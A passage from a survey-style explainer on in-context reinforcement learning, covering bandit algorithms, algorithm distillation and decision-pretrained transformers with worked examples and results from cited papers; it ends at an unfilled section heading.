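# In-context reinforcement learning and self-improvement without weight updates

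## Learning from feedback without changing the weights

A trained neural network does in-context reinforcement learning when it gets better at a task through trial, error and reward while its weights stay fixed. Most recent work uses transformers, the architecture behind large language models. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent improves because an algorithm keeps adjusting its weights as it acts. In in-context reinforcement learning, only the context changes. The context is everything the model can read when it chooses its next output, including the record of its own past actions and their results.

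*A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces the field back to 2016, when two groups trained networks with a running memory to act on their whole history. It credits the name to *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (2022), by Laskin, Wang and colleagues at DeepMind. The approach is attractive partly because it saves memory and computation. Updating a large model's weights takes a backward pass through the network, which uses a lot of both, whereas reading a longer record takes only the forward pass that the network runs anyway to produce an output.

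A much older problem, with no neural network in it, makes it sound less odd to call a system a learner when none of its parameters change.

### The multi-armed bandit

The multi-armed bandit takes its name from an old word for a slot machine. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) describes a gambler at a machine with several levers, or arms. Each arm pays out at random at its own rate, which the gambler can learn only by pulling it. Choosing an arm is an action, and the payout is the reward, which in the simplest version is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and the return is the sum of the rewards collected.

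Each pull of an arm gives both a reward and information, and the arm with the highest expected reward may not be the one that gives the most useful information. A greedy gambler always pulls the arm that looks best so far, regardless of what she could learn from the others. Russo and colleagues give an example with three arms that win 90, 80 and 70 per cent of the time. If the worst arm wins on its first two pulls, a greedy gambler who initially expected every arm to win 50 per cent of the time has no reason to switch. Further pulls bring her estimate for that arm down towards 70 per cent, but this is still above 50, so she may never try the other arms. To find out that they are better, she would have to explore, which means trying an action to learn about its reward even though another currently looks better.

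The usual measure of such losses is regret, the reward lost compared with always choosing the best action. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, write it as follows, where $\mu^*$ is the mean reward of the best arm, $\mu_j$ the mean reward of arm $j$, $n_j$ the number of times the gambler has pulled arm $j$, and $t$ the number of pulls in all:

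$$t\mu^* - \sum_j \mu_j\,\mathbb{E}[n_j]$$

If two arms pay 0.9 and 0.6 on average, a gambler who pulls the worse one 20 times out of 100 has a regret of 20 × 0.3 = 6. Lai and Robbins showed in 1985 that regret has to grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of pulls. If she makes a constant share of her pulls at random, her regret grows much faster, in proportion to the number of pulls.

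Auer and his co-authors proved that a very simple rule, UCB1 (for "upper confidence bound"), keeps regret down to logarithmic growth. After one pull of each arm, the rule always picks the arm with the highest score

$$\bar{x}_j + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_j}}$$

where $\bar{x}_j$ is the arm's average reward so far. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. It shrinks as the gambler pulls the arm and creeps up while she pulls the others.

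Suppose that after six pulls, arm A has won 3 times in 4 and arm B once in 2. A's average is 0.75 and its bonus is √(2 ln 6 / 4), about 0.95, so its score is 1.70. B's average is only 0.50, but because it has been pulled only twice, its bonus is √(2 ln 6 / 2), about 1.34, and its score is 1.84. The rule therefore picks B, even though B has the lower average. If B loses, its record is 1 in 3 and its score drops to 1.47. A's score rises to 1.74 without a new pull, because ln *t* has grown, so the rule goes back to A. If B wins, its score is 1.81 and the rule stays with B.

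The formula is the same at the eighth pull as at the seventh. Only the tally is different, and that is enough to change what the gambler does next, in a direction that pays. For rewards between 0 and 1, Auer and colleagues' guarantee caps the expected regret at $8\sum_i \ln t/\Delta_i$, where $\Delta_i$ is the gap between arm $i$ and the best arm and the sum runs over the inferior arms, plus a small constant. For arms at 0.9 and 0.6 this gives about 308 after 100,000 pulls, when a gambler who pulled at random would have lost about 15,000. (The bound is loose early on. At 100 pulls it allows a regret of about 124, and the worst possible gambler could lose only 30.)

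Thompson sampling, introduced in 1933 for a problem in clinical trials, is also a fixed rule, but it uses randomness where UCB1 uses a bonus. For each arm, it draws a random payout rate from the distribution supported by the record so far, then pulls the arm with the highest draw. In an example from Russo and colleagues, a gambler has pulled two arms a thousand times each, with 600 and 400 wins, and a third arm five times, with 2 wins. The rule then picks the first arm with a probability of about 0.82, the third with about 0.18, and the second almost never. These are the probabilities, given the record, that each arm is the best. The second and third arms have the same average, but the rule picks the third far more often because five pulls leave much more uncertainty about its payout rate than a thousand would.

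### From bandits to tasks with many steps

A bandit stays the same after every pull, but in most tasks an action changes the situation. Describing these tasks requires a state, which is the situation the agent is in when it acts. Dark Room, a test environment that Laskin and colleagues use, is a very small example. The agent starts in the middle of a 9 × 9 grid and has 20 steps. At each step it moves up, down, left or right, or stays where it is. It can observe its own coordinates but not the goal, a square that gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent is on it. The sequence of observations and actions in one attempt is a trajectory. The return is again the sum of the rewards, though many authors multiply later rewards by a discount factor below 1 so that early ones count for more.

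Credit is harder to assign than in the bandit because a reward at step 12 depends on the steps that led to it, and the agent has to work out which of them mattered. Exploration also takes longer. An attempt of 20 steps reaches at most 20 of the other 80 squares, so a perfect search of the whole room needs at least four attempts, and an agent that forgets everything between attempts can search forever.

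The notation for an agent that remembers is short. An ordinary policy is $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, the probability of action $a$ in state $s$ under weights $\theta$. The in-context policy takes one more input:

$$\pi_\theta(a \mid s, C_t)$$

*Context Value Informed In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the extra input, or context, changes as the agent acts. The initial context $C_0$ is empty. After each step, the system appends the state, action and reward $(s_t, a_t, r_t)$ to $C_t$ to form $C_{t+1}$, while the weights $\theta$ stay fixed. The context carries over when the agent starts a new attempt, and once the window is full, the oldest entries drop out.

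With frozen weights, $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ always gives the same action probabilities in a given square of the Dark Room. A policy that also conditions on the record $C_t$, written $\pi_\theta(a \mid s, C_t)$, can send the agent left at first, then up and to the right from the same square once the record contains a reward in the upper right corner. Zhang and colleagues point out that if the pair $(s_t, C_t)$ counts as the state, the policy does not change. It is a fixed function of a growing input, just as UCB1 is a fixed function of a growing tally.

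### In-weights learning and learning from demonstrations

The contrast is with in-weights learning, the term that Laskin and colleagues use for learning that updates the network's parameters. Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, set the two side by side. An in-weights learner turns its experience $\tau$ into new parameters,

$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta;\tau),$$

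where $\mathcal{L}$ is a measure of error and $\alpha$ the size of the step, and then acts with $\pi_{\theta'}(a \mid s)$. An in-context learner puts $\tau$ into $C_t$ and acts with the old $\theta$. It follows that clearing the context wipes out everything the in-context learner has picked up, while the in-weights learner keeps its gains.

In-context learning depends on earlier in-weights learning to produce a $\theta$ that makes good use of the record. Algorithm distillation does this by training a transformer to imitate the whole history of another learner. Other methods train directly for reward summed over several attempts, while language-model agents rely largely on their general training. According to Moeini and colleagues, the leading hypothesis is that the trained network's forward pass runs some reinforcement learning algorithm, known or unknown, on the context. This has not been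 confirmed for most systems.

Ordinary in-context learning is older and simpler. Someone writes a few solved examples into a language model's prompt, and the model handles a new case in the same manner, again with frozen weights. The examples come from outside and contain the right answers. A bandit player, by contrast, sees only a score for the arm she pulled. Because her evidence depends on her own choices, she has to explore, unlike a model given solved examples.

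Decision-making models can depend on outside examples in the same way. Laskin and colleagues cite Gato, a DeepMind model whose tasks include playing games and controlling robots. It can take on a new task after an expert demonstration in its prompt, but it does not improve by trial and error. They explain that the training data of such models show no learning progress, or that the context is too short to capture it. Run and Ding accordingly exclude fixed prompts, one-off document retrieval and chatbot memory, unless what the system retains changes its later decisions in an environment where it acts repeatedly. The border is not sharp, however, because Moeini and colleagues count imitation among the reinforcement learning algorithms that a forward pass might carry out, so their definition includes a system that copies the best attempt in its own record.

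### What "episode" means

In textbook reinforcement learning, an episode is one attempt at a task from start to finish, and only changes to the weights carry over to the next episode. In most work on in-context learning, the environment resets between episodes while the context is kept, and performance improves from one episode to the next within a single context.

Papers on this topic use the word "trial" for different units. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) uses it for a series of episodes on the same task, and its network keeps its memory between the episodes of a trial but loses it between trials. In the paper's bandit experiments each pull counts as an episode, so a trial is a series of pulls. Laskin and colleagues use "trial" for a single pull, describing their bandit as having 10 arms and 100 trials.

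An episode is one complete attempt at a task, and one context can hold several. For bandits, the unit is a single pull. An agent's best behavior depends on whether the goal is to maximize return over the current episode or over several. If only the current episode counts, searching is worthwhile only if it raises the return before the episode ends. But when the total over five episodes counts, an agent in the Dark Room can spend the whole first episode searching, get a return of zero, and still end with a higher total.

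### What counts as improvement in context

The test procedure that Laskin and colleagues use has become common. They sample a task that the network did not see in training, start with an empty context, and measure the return of each episode as the network acts with frozen weights and the record of its interactions builds up in the context. In-context improvement appears as a return that rises from episode to episode. If the return is high and flat from the start, the test shows only that the network could already do the task.

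A rise in returns means little without a comparison, because returns also vary by luck, and in a sequence of different tasks the later ones may be easier. The natural baseline is the same frozen network with its context reset before every attempt. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) uses this baseline for language-model agents that work through a stream of tasks, and reports each gain as the percentage-point increase in success rate over the frozen model with no retained context. The weights also need to stay frozen during the test, because otherwise, as Run and Ding observe, any gain may come from in-weights learning.

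Testing on unseen tasks rules out plain memorisation, but Moeini and colleagues suspect that some early systems only identified the most similar training task and then behaved as if they were in it. This also produces a rising curve, because identification gets easier as the record grows, but it fails on a task unlike any in training. Laskin and colleagues designed their bandit to expose this. The better rewards were on odd-numbered arms 95 per cent of the time in training and on even-numbered arms 95 per cent of the time in the test, so a habit from training would lead the network to the wrong arms.

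Run and Ding are stricter still, and think that good results on unseen tasks are not enough. They propose holding the current observation fixed and swapping the context. To pass, the network must choose differently and get a higher return from the context with better evidence about the current task. Their main concern is tasks that change midway, where an old record can mislead, so they would also measure how quickly an agent recovers after the change. Zhang and colleagues found that, even on a fixed task, agents trained by algorithm distillation sometimes suffered sharp drops in return as they went on, which an average over all episodes can hide.

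None of these tests isolates the effect of the reward. In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) gave a frozen language model its own past attempts with their scores, and it performed well above the same model without any context. When they inverted the scores, so that good attempts had low scores and bad ones had high scores, its performance hardly changed. The same inversion would make UCB1 favor the worst arm.

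## Imitating the record of another learner: algorithm distillation

Algorithm distillation, the method that Laskin and colleagues introduced in 2022, trains a transformer to predict the next action of another learner at every stage of that learner's progress. (Distillation is the usual word for training one model to reproduce the behavior of another.)

### How the method works

The researchers start with a family of related tasks, such as the Dark Room with its goal in different squares, and run an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, called the source, on many of them. Each run begins with an untrained network and updates its weights until it solves its one task. The researchers save every observation, action and reward in order, from the learner's first poor episodes to its last good ones, and call this record a learning history. For the Dark Room they collected 2,000 histories.

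Next they train a causal transformer, which is one whose prediction at each point depends only on what came earlier. Whole histories are too long for this, because a transformer's computation grows with the square of the length of its input, so the training draws random stretches that span several episodes. At each step of a stretch, the transformer gives a probability to every possible action, and the training adjusts its weights to reduce the loss

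$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\log P_\theta\big(a_t^{(n)} \mid h_{t-1}^{(n)},\, o_t^{(n)}\big)$$

Here $n$ indexes the histories, $o_t$ is the current observation, $a_t$ is the action the source took, and $h_{t-1}$ contains the observations, actions and rewards before step $t$. A step adds 0.69 to the loss if the transformer gave the source's action a probability of 0.5, and 3.0 if it gave 0.05. Rewards are part of the input, but the loss doesn't favor high rewards, so the transformer is trained to predict the source's bad actions as much as its good ones.

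Finally, the researchers freeze the weights and give the transformer a new task without a demonstration. Its context is a queue of the latest steps, which it has to fill itself.

### Why copying a learner means copying its improvement

In the same square of the Dark Room, the source moves more or less at random in the early episodes of a history and heads for the goal in the late ones. A transformer therefore can't predict the source's actions well from the current square alone. It has to infer from the preceding episodes how good the source has become and how its policy is about to change. Laskin and colleagues call the result a policy improvement operator. Given a record of poor play, the transformer produces slightly better play, which enters the record and leads to better play again.

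Ma, Zheng and Xiao (2026), in *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation*, use Bayes' rule to derive what a perfect imitator would do. With $x_t$ for the context and $M$ for a task, its action probabilities are

$$\pi^*(a_t \mid x_t) = \sum_M P(M \mid x_t)\, P(a_t \mid x_t, M)$$

The first factor is the probability that the task is $M$, given the record. The second is the probability that the source would take action $a_t$ at this stage of learning task $M$. Suppose the record gives a 70 per cent chance that the goal is on the right and a 30 per cent chance that it is on the left, and the source would by now go straight to the goal in either case. The perfect imitator then goes right with probability 0.7.

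The formula holds only for records that the source could have produced on the training tasks, so it gives no guarantee for a new kind of task. The weighting over tasks makes no difference when the record is complete, because a source that learns only from its own experience would act the same way after the same full record, whatever the task. The weighting matters when the context lacks some of the experience that shaped the source. This is the normal case in practice, since the window covers a few episodes out of hundreds or thousands.

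### One run in the Dark Room

This example follows the steps of the method with invented numbers. The agent starts each episode at (5, 5), the hidden goal is at (7, 8), and the context holds four episodes, or 80 steps. In episode 1 the record contains no evidence favoring any direction, so the model spreads its predicted probabilities over all five actions. The agent wanders for 20 steps and its return is 0. In episodes 2 and 3 it wanders through other parts of the room, and its return is again 0.

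In episode 4 the agent steps on (7, 8) at step 12, receives a reward of 1, and then moves away. The context now contains a reward at a known position. In the training histories, the source usually came back to a square more often after a reward there, so the transformer now assigns higher probability to moves up and to the right. In episode 5 the agent reaches the goal at step 9 and stays for three steps, for a return of 3. By episode 9 it takes the shortest route of five moves and then chooses "stay" until the end. It collects a reward at every step from 5 to 20, for a return of 16, the maximum for this goal.

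When episode 9 begins, the queue holds episodes 5 to 8, and the first discovery of the goal has already dropped out. Losing it does no harm, because each of those four episodes contains a reward at the same square. A network trained on slow learners may take far longer than this. Laskin and colleagues let each Dark Room run last 1,000 episodes and averaged over 100 runs with five separately trained transformers.

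### Results on the four kinds of task

For the 10-arm bandit, the source was an upper-confidence-bound rule in the same family as UCB1. One comparison was RL², a network that learns through its own practice to collect reward over several attempts. Both RL² and the distilled transformer learned bandits like those in training, but only the distilled transformer coped when the good arms switched from odd-numbered to even-numbered ones. It did nearly as well as the source rule. It must therefore have picked up something of how the rule tries and compares arms.

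In the Dark Room, the distilled transformer's return rose over successive episodes to the level RL² reached after a billion steps of training. The transformer also matched RL² in a harder version with a 17 × 17 grid and a single reward per episode, where nearly every reward in the record is zero.

Dark Key-to-Door tests whether the method generalises to new combinations. The agent has 50 steps to find an invisible key and then an invisible door, with a reward of 1 for each. Since the key and the door can each be in any of 81 squares, there are 81 × 81 = 6,561 possible tasks. The transformer was trained on fewer than 2,000 of them, and it played near-optimally on test tasks that were mostly new to it. The variety of training tasks was essential. In a separate test, transformers trained on 1, 9 or 18 tasks did not improve in context on new ones. Those trained on 37 to 151 tasks improved a little,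 and those trained on 1,212 or 2,424 did best.

The last environment, Watermaze, is a simulated 3D version of a classic laboratory test in which an animal searches a pool for a hidden platform. The agent sees 72 × 96 pixel images instead of coordinates and can navigate by colored patterns on the walls. The platform can be anywhere, so the number of tasks is unlimited. After training on 4,000 histories, the transformer improved over 160 episodes and came within 13 per cent of RL².

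### Expert records and short contexts

To test whether the learning progress in the data mattered, Laskin and colleagues trained the same transformer, with the same multi-episode context, on expert trajectories only. Its return stayed flat or fell in both versions of the Dark Room and in Watermaze. They explain that an expert goes straight to the goal, so its trajectories contain no searching, but a new task can be solved only by searching first. The transformer improved slightly in Key-to-Door, where the agent starts each episode in a random square and sometimes started near the key.

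They also started the context with another agent's play, which ranged from nearly random to nearly expert. The expert-trained network improved slightly on that play and then stayed at about the same level. The distilled network kept improving until it was near-optimal, and did so sooner when the initial play was better. The two networks differed only in their training data, so this is good evidence that the distilled network learned to improve from the histories.

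The length of the context also mattered. On one of the grid tasks (the paper's text names Dark Room, but the plot's caption names Key-to-Door), improvement first appeared when the context was about as long as one episode. Laskin and colleagues think this is because the context still holds most of the previous episode when a new one starts. Near-optimal learning needed a context of two to four episodes. The network's attention maps are consistent with this, since its predictions draw on steps from several earlier episodes.

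All these results date from 2022 and come from toy environments. The transformer had four layers, and episodes in the grids and Watermaze lasted at most 50 steps. The researchers chose short episodes so that several would fit in the context, and they ruled out Atari games partly because a single episode can run to thousands of steps.

### Faster than the source, but with a slightly lower ceiling

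The distilled transformer needs fewer steps than the algorithm it imitates, partly because of how the source algorithm collects its experience. For the Dark tasks, the source ran 100 copies of the agent, called actors, in parallel and pooled their experience to update one network. Each actor's history went into the transformer's training data separately. If the shared network needs 100,000 episodes in all to solve a task, each actor plays only 1,000 of them, but its record covers the full progression from random play to success. A transformer that imitates such records improves at the pace shown in a single actor's record, and because it plays alone, it needs about a hundredth of the total experience.

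The researchers also trained a transformer that learned much faster than its source, an algorithm with a single actor. They ran the source on 2,048 Key-to-Door tasks for 2,000 episodes each and kept only every tenth episode. In the shortened histories, each episode is ten episodes of learning ahead of the one before it, so the transformer learned to make that much progress from one episode to the next. This is presumably possible because the source starts every task from scratch, while the transformer's weights already contain what the tasks have in common, such as the fact that goals do not move.

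With enough steps, the source algorithm still reaches a slightly higher return. Laskin and colleagues point out that it trains a separate network for every task, while the distilled model uses one set of frozen weights for all tasks. They did not test whether this explains the gap, and small imitation errors could have the same effect.

### Variants that need less data or remember more

Running a source algorithm on thousands of tasks takes a lot of computation, and the ability to learn in context can appear late in training or fade again. In *N-Gram Induction Heads for In-Context RL*, Zisman, Nikulin and colleagues (2024) addressed both problems by building part of this ability into the network. Transformers often develop induction heads during training, which are attention patterns that find earlier places in a sequence where the same items occurred and use what followed them. Zisman and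 colleagues added a ready-made layer that looks for matching runs of *n* items. In a grid, this amounts to looking up what happened the last time the agent passed through the same squares.

With only 100 training goals in Key-to-Door, the modified transformer was near-optimal, while plain algorithm distillation stopped improving at a lower level. By the researchers' estimate, the modified version needed up to 27 times less data than the original method. It was also easier to tune. In one Dark Room experiment, a random search found the best training settings after just over 20 tries, against more than 400 for the plain version. The layer also worked on images after a separate network converted each one into a small grid of codes that the layer could match exactly. With only ten training goals, however, neither version generalised.

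Other variants address the length of the record. In *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba*, Beaussant and Mounsif (2025) replaced the transformer with Mamba, a network that carries a running summary from step to step, so its computation grows only linearly with input length. Mamba outperformed a transformer of similar size on all four simulated robot tasks they tested, which had episodes of 50 to 200 steps. The difference was small on two tasks and large on the other two.

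Their tests of context length also qualify the earlier finding that two to four episodes are enough. On the simplest task, moving a two-jointed arm to an unknown point, a shorter context led to faster learning. But when a simulated cheetah had to run at an unknown target speed, the network learned only when the context held a whole history, with only every eighth episode kept. The required context seems to depend on the task. These comparisons rest on three training runs and ten test tasks per environment. On three of the four tasks, Mamba finished clearly below the source.

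Ma and colleagues keep the transformer but compress its input. When the window fills up, a second transformer condenses the older steps into a summary of fixed size, and only the most recent steps stay in full. Each later compression also includes the previous summary. To test the memory, they interrupted a bandit task after 50 pulls with a series of meaningless actions that gave no reward, then resumed it for another 50 pulls. Plain algorithm distillation with an equally short window lost the early evidence and had to explore again. A version with a window long enough for the whole run handled the 50-step interruption it was trained on, but did much worse when the interruption lasted 100 or 200 steps. The summary version matched the source rule at all these lengths.

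Compression also reduced the computation per action to 19 per cent of the plain method's in the Dark Room, 42 per cent in Key-to-Door and 7 per cent on a set of robot tasks. But training has to pass corrections back through a chain of summaries, which Ma and colleagues found hard to keep stable.

### Variants that do more than imitate

An imitator's performance depends on the quality of the play it copies. *Yes, Q-learning Helps Offline In-Context RL* (Tarasov, Nikulin and colleagues, 2025) keeps the transformer and the saved histories but changes the training objective. The network learns to estimate the value of each action, which is the total future reward expected after it, and takes the action with the highest estimate. For tasks with continuous movements, a separate output chooses the action. Because the training target partly depends on the recorded rewards, the network can learn from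 a bad move without copying it.

They compared the two approaches on more than 150 datasets, scoring each by its average return over the test episodes divided by an expert's return. On unseen goals in the grid tasks, the best version, conservative Q-learning, scored 28.8 per cent higher than algorithm distillation. It gives low value estimates to actions that are rare in the data. The gap was especially large when the histories included only the early stage of learning, when performance was still poor. Distillation never scored above 0.4 on these. Distillation also did worse on average when the researchers shuffled the trajectories, so that the data no longer showed steady progress. On late, near-expert data from many goals, distillation was competitive.

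The value-based networks also did better in XLand-MiniGrid, a more varied collection of grid tasks with different rules, scoring between 0.40 and 0.46 against 0.22 for distillation. Tarasov and colleagues used only 1 per cent of the available data, and distillation had earlier reached about 0.4 with all of it, so the value-based networks' main advantage may be that they need less data. None of the methods did well on grids whose two halves had different movement rules, a combination absent from the training data.

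Even if the source eventually succeeds, a network that copies whole learning histories also inherits the source's ways of exploring and assigning credit, as *Filtering Learning Histories Enhances In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes. It inherits the source's slowness too. Many reinforcement learning algorithms deliberately limit how much the policy can change in one update, so the source may repeat poor actions for some time after it has found something better. Son, Lee and Kim (2025), in *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for In-Context Model-Based Planning*, train the transformer to predict the results of actions as well: the next observation, the reward and the return over the rest of the episode. Before each move, the system samples several candidate actions, uses these predictions to simulate what would follow, and takes the first action of the most promising sequence.

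They tested this on Meta-World, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm. Each test used one type of task with new positions for the object and the goal. The table gives success rates in per cent for algorithm distillation and the in-context decision transformer, a related method in which each high-level decision guides several actions.

| Method | Reach | Push | Pick and place | Sweep | Insert peg |
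|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm distillation | 86 | 88 | 96 | 67 | 73 |
| Algorithm distillation with planning | 84 | 87 | 97 | 71 | 83 |
| In-context decision transformer | 100 | 94 | 95 | 96 | 76 |
| In-context decision transformer with planning | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 87 |

For algorithm distillation, planning clearly helped only with inserting the peg. On the first three tasks, it made a difference of one or two points in either direction. The quality of the source mattered far more. When Son and colleagues took their histories from another algorithm, which they had not tuned for these tasks, the decision transformer's success rate fell from 95 to 17 per cent on picking and placing and from 96 to 4 per cent on sweeping. Planning changed these figures to 20 and 3 per cent. Planning also requires more computation for each action, because the system runs the network for every step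 it simulates.

### Larger and more varied environments

In most of these experiments, the test tasks closely resembled the training tasks. Two related projects have tried to train one network across many kinds of control problem. *Vintix* (2025) used algorithm distillation on a combined dataset from several domains. On its training tasks, the model could correct itself until it performed as well as the demonstrations, but there was only preliminary evidence that it adapted to variations of those tasks. *Vintix II* (2026) has a larger dataset and replaces algorithm distillation with a decision-pretrained transformer, which learns to predict the best action instead of the source algorithm's next action. It performs well across multiple domains, with or without a few demonstrations. However, it cannot transfer to entirely new domains because the network still depends on the number of inputs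 and outputs in each domain. Its dataset also contains less than one token (one unit of input) per network parameter, while research on large language models suggests about 20.

The clearest negative result of 2026 is in *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2026). The paper tests both algorithm distillation and decision-pretrained transformers in OvercookedV2, a cooperative game in which two players prepare and deliver dishes. Each player sees only part of the kitchen, the recipe changes after every correct delivery, and players lose points for wrong deliveries. The partner's policy stays fixed throughout, so an agent that learns in context could in principle work out the partner's habits from the record and adjust to them.

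Jing and colleagues tested the agents with unfamiliar partners in familiar kitchens, and separately in unfamiliar kitchens. In both cases the agents often scored lower than a player that acted at random, and their returns did not clearly rise over the episodes. The penalty for wrong deliveries may help explain the below-random scores, since a random player seldom completes a dish. Neither changing the length of the context nor adding the partner's actions to it solved the problem.

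## Predicting the best action: decision-pretrained transformers

A transformer trained to imitate another learner copies its inefficient steps as well as its progress. *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Xie and colleagues, 2023) instead trains a decision-pretrained transformer (DPT) to predict the best action in a task from a record of past interactions in that task. The records don't have to show a learner improving, and the training objective has no exploration term. Yet when DPT starts a new bandit task with an empty context, it explores about as well as algorithms designed for exploration.

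### How the training works

Each training example starts with a task drawn at random from a family, such as five-armed bandits with different payouts. The researchers collect a record $D$ of play in this task. Each entry holds a state, an action, the reward and the next state. The play can come from an expert, another learning algorithm or random moves. The researchers then pick a query state and label it with the optimal action $a^\star$. Labeling is easy in a simulated bandit, because whoever set the payouts knows which arm is best.

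The network reads the query state and the record and gives a probability to every action. Training reduces the loss

$$-\sum_{j}\log M_\theta\big(a^\star \mid s_{\text{query}}, D_j\big)$$

where $M_\theta$ is the network and $D_j$ the first $j$ entries of the record. Algorithm distillation uses the same kind of loss (cross-entropy), but its target is the source's next move, good or bad. DPT has to predict the best move however poor the play in its record. Because the sum covers records of every length, the network practises with a handful of entries as well as with hundreds.

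If someone supplies a record after training, the network takes the action it gives the highest probability. Without a record, the context starts empty, the network samples each action from its own probabilities, and the system adds every finished episode to the record. The probabilities are spread out at first and concentrate as evidence comes in, so the network keeps trying an action as long as it gives that action a real chance of being best.

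### Labels instead of learning histories

Unlike algorithm distillation, DPT can train on almost any interaction data, and Lee and colleagues left out the position markers that encode the order of a transformer's input. However, its labels require knowing the best action in every training task.

When the optimal action is unknown, a trained agent can supply the label. In a 10 × 10 version of the Dark Room, Lee and colleagues ran PPO (proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm) on 80 training tasks for 1,000 episodes each, and took both the records and the labels from these runs. The resulting network did as well as one trained on truly optimal labels. It also beat algorithm distillation trained on the same data, so the advantage came from the prediction target. When they replaced the PPO records with random play and kept the PPO labels, performance dropped only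 slightly. The method still needs a solution to each training task, but the records need not show how an agent learned it.

Lee and colleagues compared DPT with standard algorithms on five-armed bandits, where each arm had an average reward between 0 and 1 plus random noise. Over 500 pulls, DPT's regret matched that of an upper-confidence-bound rule and of Thompson sampling, and it also worked at noise levels absent from its training. When it had to choose one arm from a fixed record of past pulls, it did much better than the greedy rule.

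Lee and colleagues tested DPT on 20 Dark Room goals that it had not seen in training. Given a record of random play with an average return of 1.1, DPT earned 61.5. Algorithm distillation did worse from the same poor records. They attribute this to its training, which teaches it to infer a better policy than the one in the record, but not necessarily the optimal one. Starting from an empty context, DPT solved the tasks faster than algorithm distillation and reached a higher return than RL².

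DPT can also outperform the algorithm that collected its data. In one experiment, the payout of one arm gave information about the others, but the training data came from a form of Thompson sampling that ignored this structure. DPT learned to use the structure, did far better than that algorithm, and came close to a specialised rule that is given a description of the structure in advance.

### Why an ideal model does Thompson sampling

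The loss is lowest when the network's probability for each action matches how often that action is best among the training tasks that could have produced the record. Thompson sampling picks actions with these same probabilities, so a network that has minimised its loss and samples from its output does Thompson sampling without being programmed to.

Take a bandit with two arms, where arm A has 3 wins and 1 loss and arm B is untried. If every payout rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely beforehand, the distribution of an arm's rate after $w$ wins and $l$ losses is Beta($w+1$, $l+1$), whose mean is $(w+1)/(w+l+2)$. Arm A has Beta(4,2), with a mean of 2/3. Arm B has Beta(1,1), which is flat. If A's true rate is $x$, then B's rate is higher with probability $1-x$. Averaging over A's distribution gives

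$$P(\text{B is best}) = 1 - \mathbb{E}[x] = 1 - \tfrac{2}{3} = \tfrac{1}{3}$$

so Thompson sampling picks B one time in three.

Suppose the training set contains many two-armed bandits with random payout rates, and a few thousand of the records show exactly these results. B is the better arm in about a third of those tasks. The network's average loss on them is about 0.64 if it gives B a probability of 1/3, compared with 0.69 at 1/2 and 0.84 at 1/10. Training therefore pushes the output towards 1/3, without requiring the network to represent a Beta distribution.

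The order of A's four results makes no difference. If the loss had come on the first pull or the last, A would still have Beta(4,2) and B would still have a probability of 1/3.

Lee and colleagues prove more generally that, under their assumptions, DPT produces every trajectory with exactly the same probability as posterior sampling, which extends Thompson sampling to tasks with several steps. In posterior sampling, the player draws one complete task from those consistent with the record, weighted by how probable each is, and follows the best policy for that task through a whole episode.

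### What the proof assumes

The strongest assumption is that the network's probabilities equal the true ones for every record. This requires enough data and a network flexible enough to represent those probabilities.

The records must also come from a player with no inside knowledge of the task. If the player knows which arm is best and tends to pull it, the choice to pull A four times and B never is itself evidence for A, and B's probability should be below 1/3. Lee and colleagues trained a second network on records that included expert play, and it became more cautious, choosing arms with a solid record. If players have no inside knowledge and can all produce the same records, the ideal network is the same whichever of them collected the data.

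For tasks with several steps, the theorem covers a modified network that also receives its own earlier moves in the current episode as input. The experiments use a simpler network without this input, which Lee and colleagues call a convenient approximation. The difference matters when, for example, the goal is equally likely to be on the left or the right. Posterior sampling picks one side and keeps going, but the simpler network samples afresh at each step and can switch back and forth.

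Their regret bound also includes a factor for how much more likely a task is at test time than in training. If a test task had zero probability in training, this factor is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing, although the experiments suggest that the network often handles such tasks.

Lin, Bai and Mei (2023), in *Transformers as Decision Makers*, replace the perfect fit with an error bound. They treat algorithm distillation and DPT as two cases of one method, in which a network learns to predict the actions of an "expert" from records that a possibly different algorithm collected. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the total reward of the trained network over $T$ steps differs from that of its ideal target by at most

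$$c\,T^2\sqrt{\mathcal{R}}\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log(\mathcal{N}T/\delta)}{n}}+\sqrt{\varepsilon}\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of training records and $c$ is an unspecified constant. $\mathcal{N}$ measures how many distinct behaviors the network can express, and $\varepsilon$ measures how far its best possible weights fall short of the target. $\mathcal{R}$ grows with the difference between the target's play and the play in the records.

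For algorithm distillation, $\mathcal{R}$ is 1 and the target is the source, so more data cannot make up for a poor source. The target of DPT is Thompson sampling, whoever collected the records, but $\mathcal{R}$ can be very large. If the records came from random pulls of five arms and the target always pulled the same arm, $\mathcal{R}$ would be $5^T$, which is nearly 10 million after ten pulls. Lee and colleagues' results with random play show that DPT can do much better in practice than this worst case suggests.

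The bound is also too loose to be useful for small experiments. Over 500 pulls with rewards between −1 and 1, two players' total rewards can differ by at most 1,000. If $c$ and $\mathcal{R}$ are 1 and $\varepsilon$ is 0, the bound drops below that only with more than about 380,000 records, and a network of any substantial size would need many more. However, for bandits with the kind of hidden structure described above, Lin and colleagues do construct a transformer that approximates Thompson sampling as closely as desired, with a number of layers that grows roughly with $\sqrt{T}$.

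### Testing trained networks for posterior sampling

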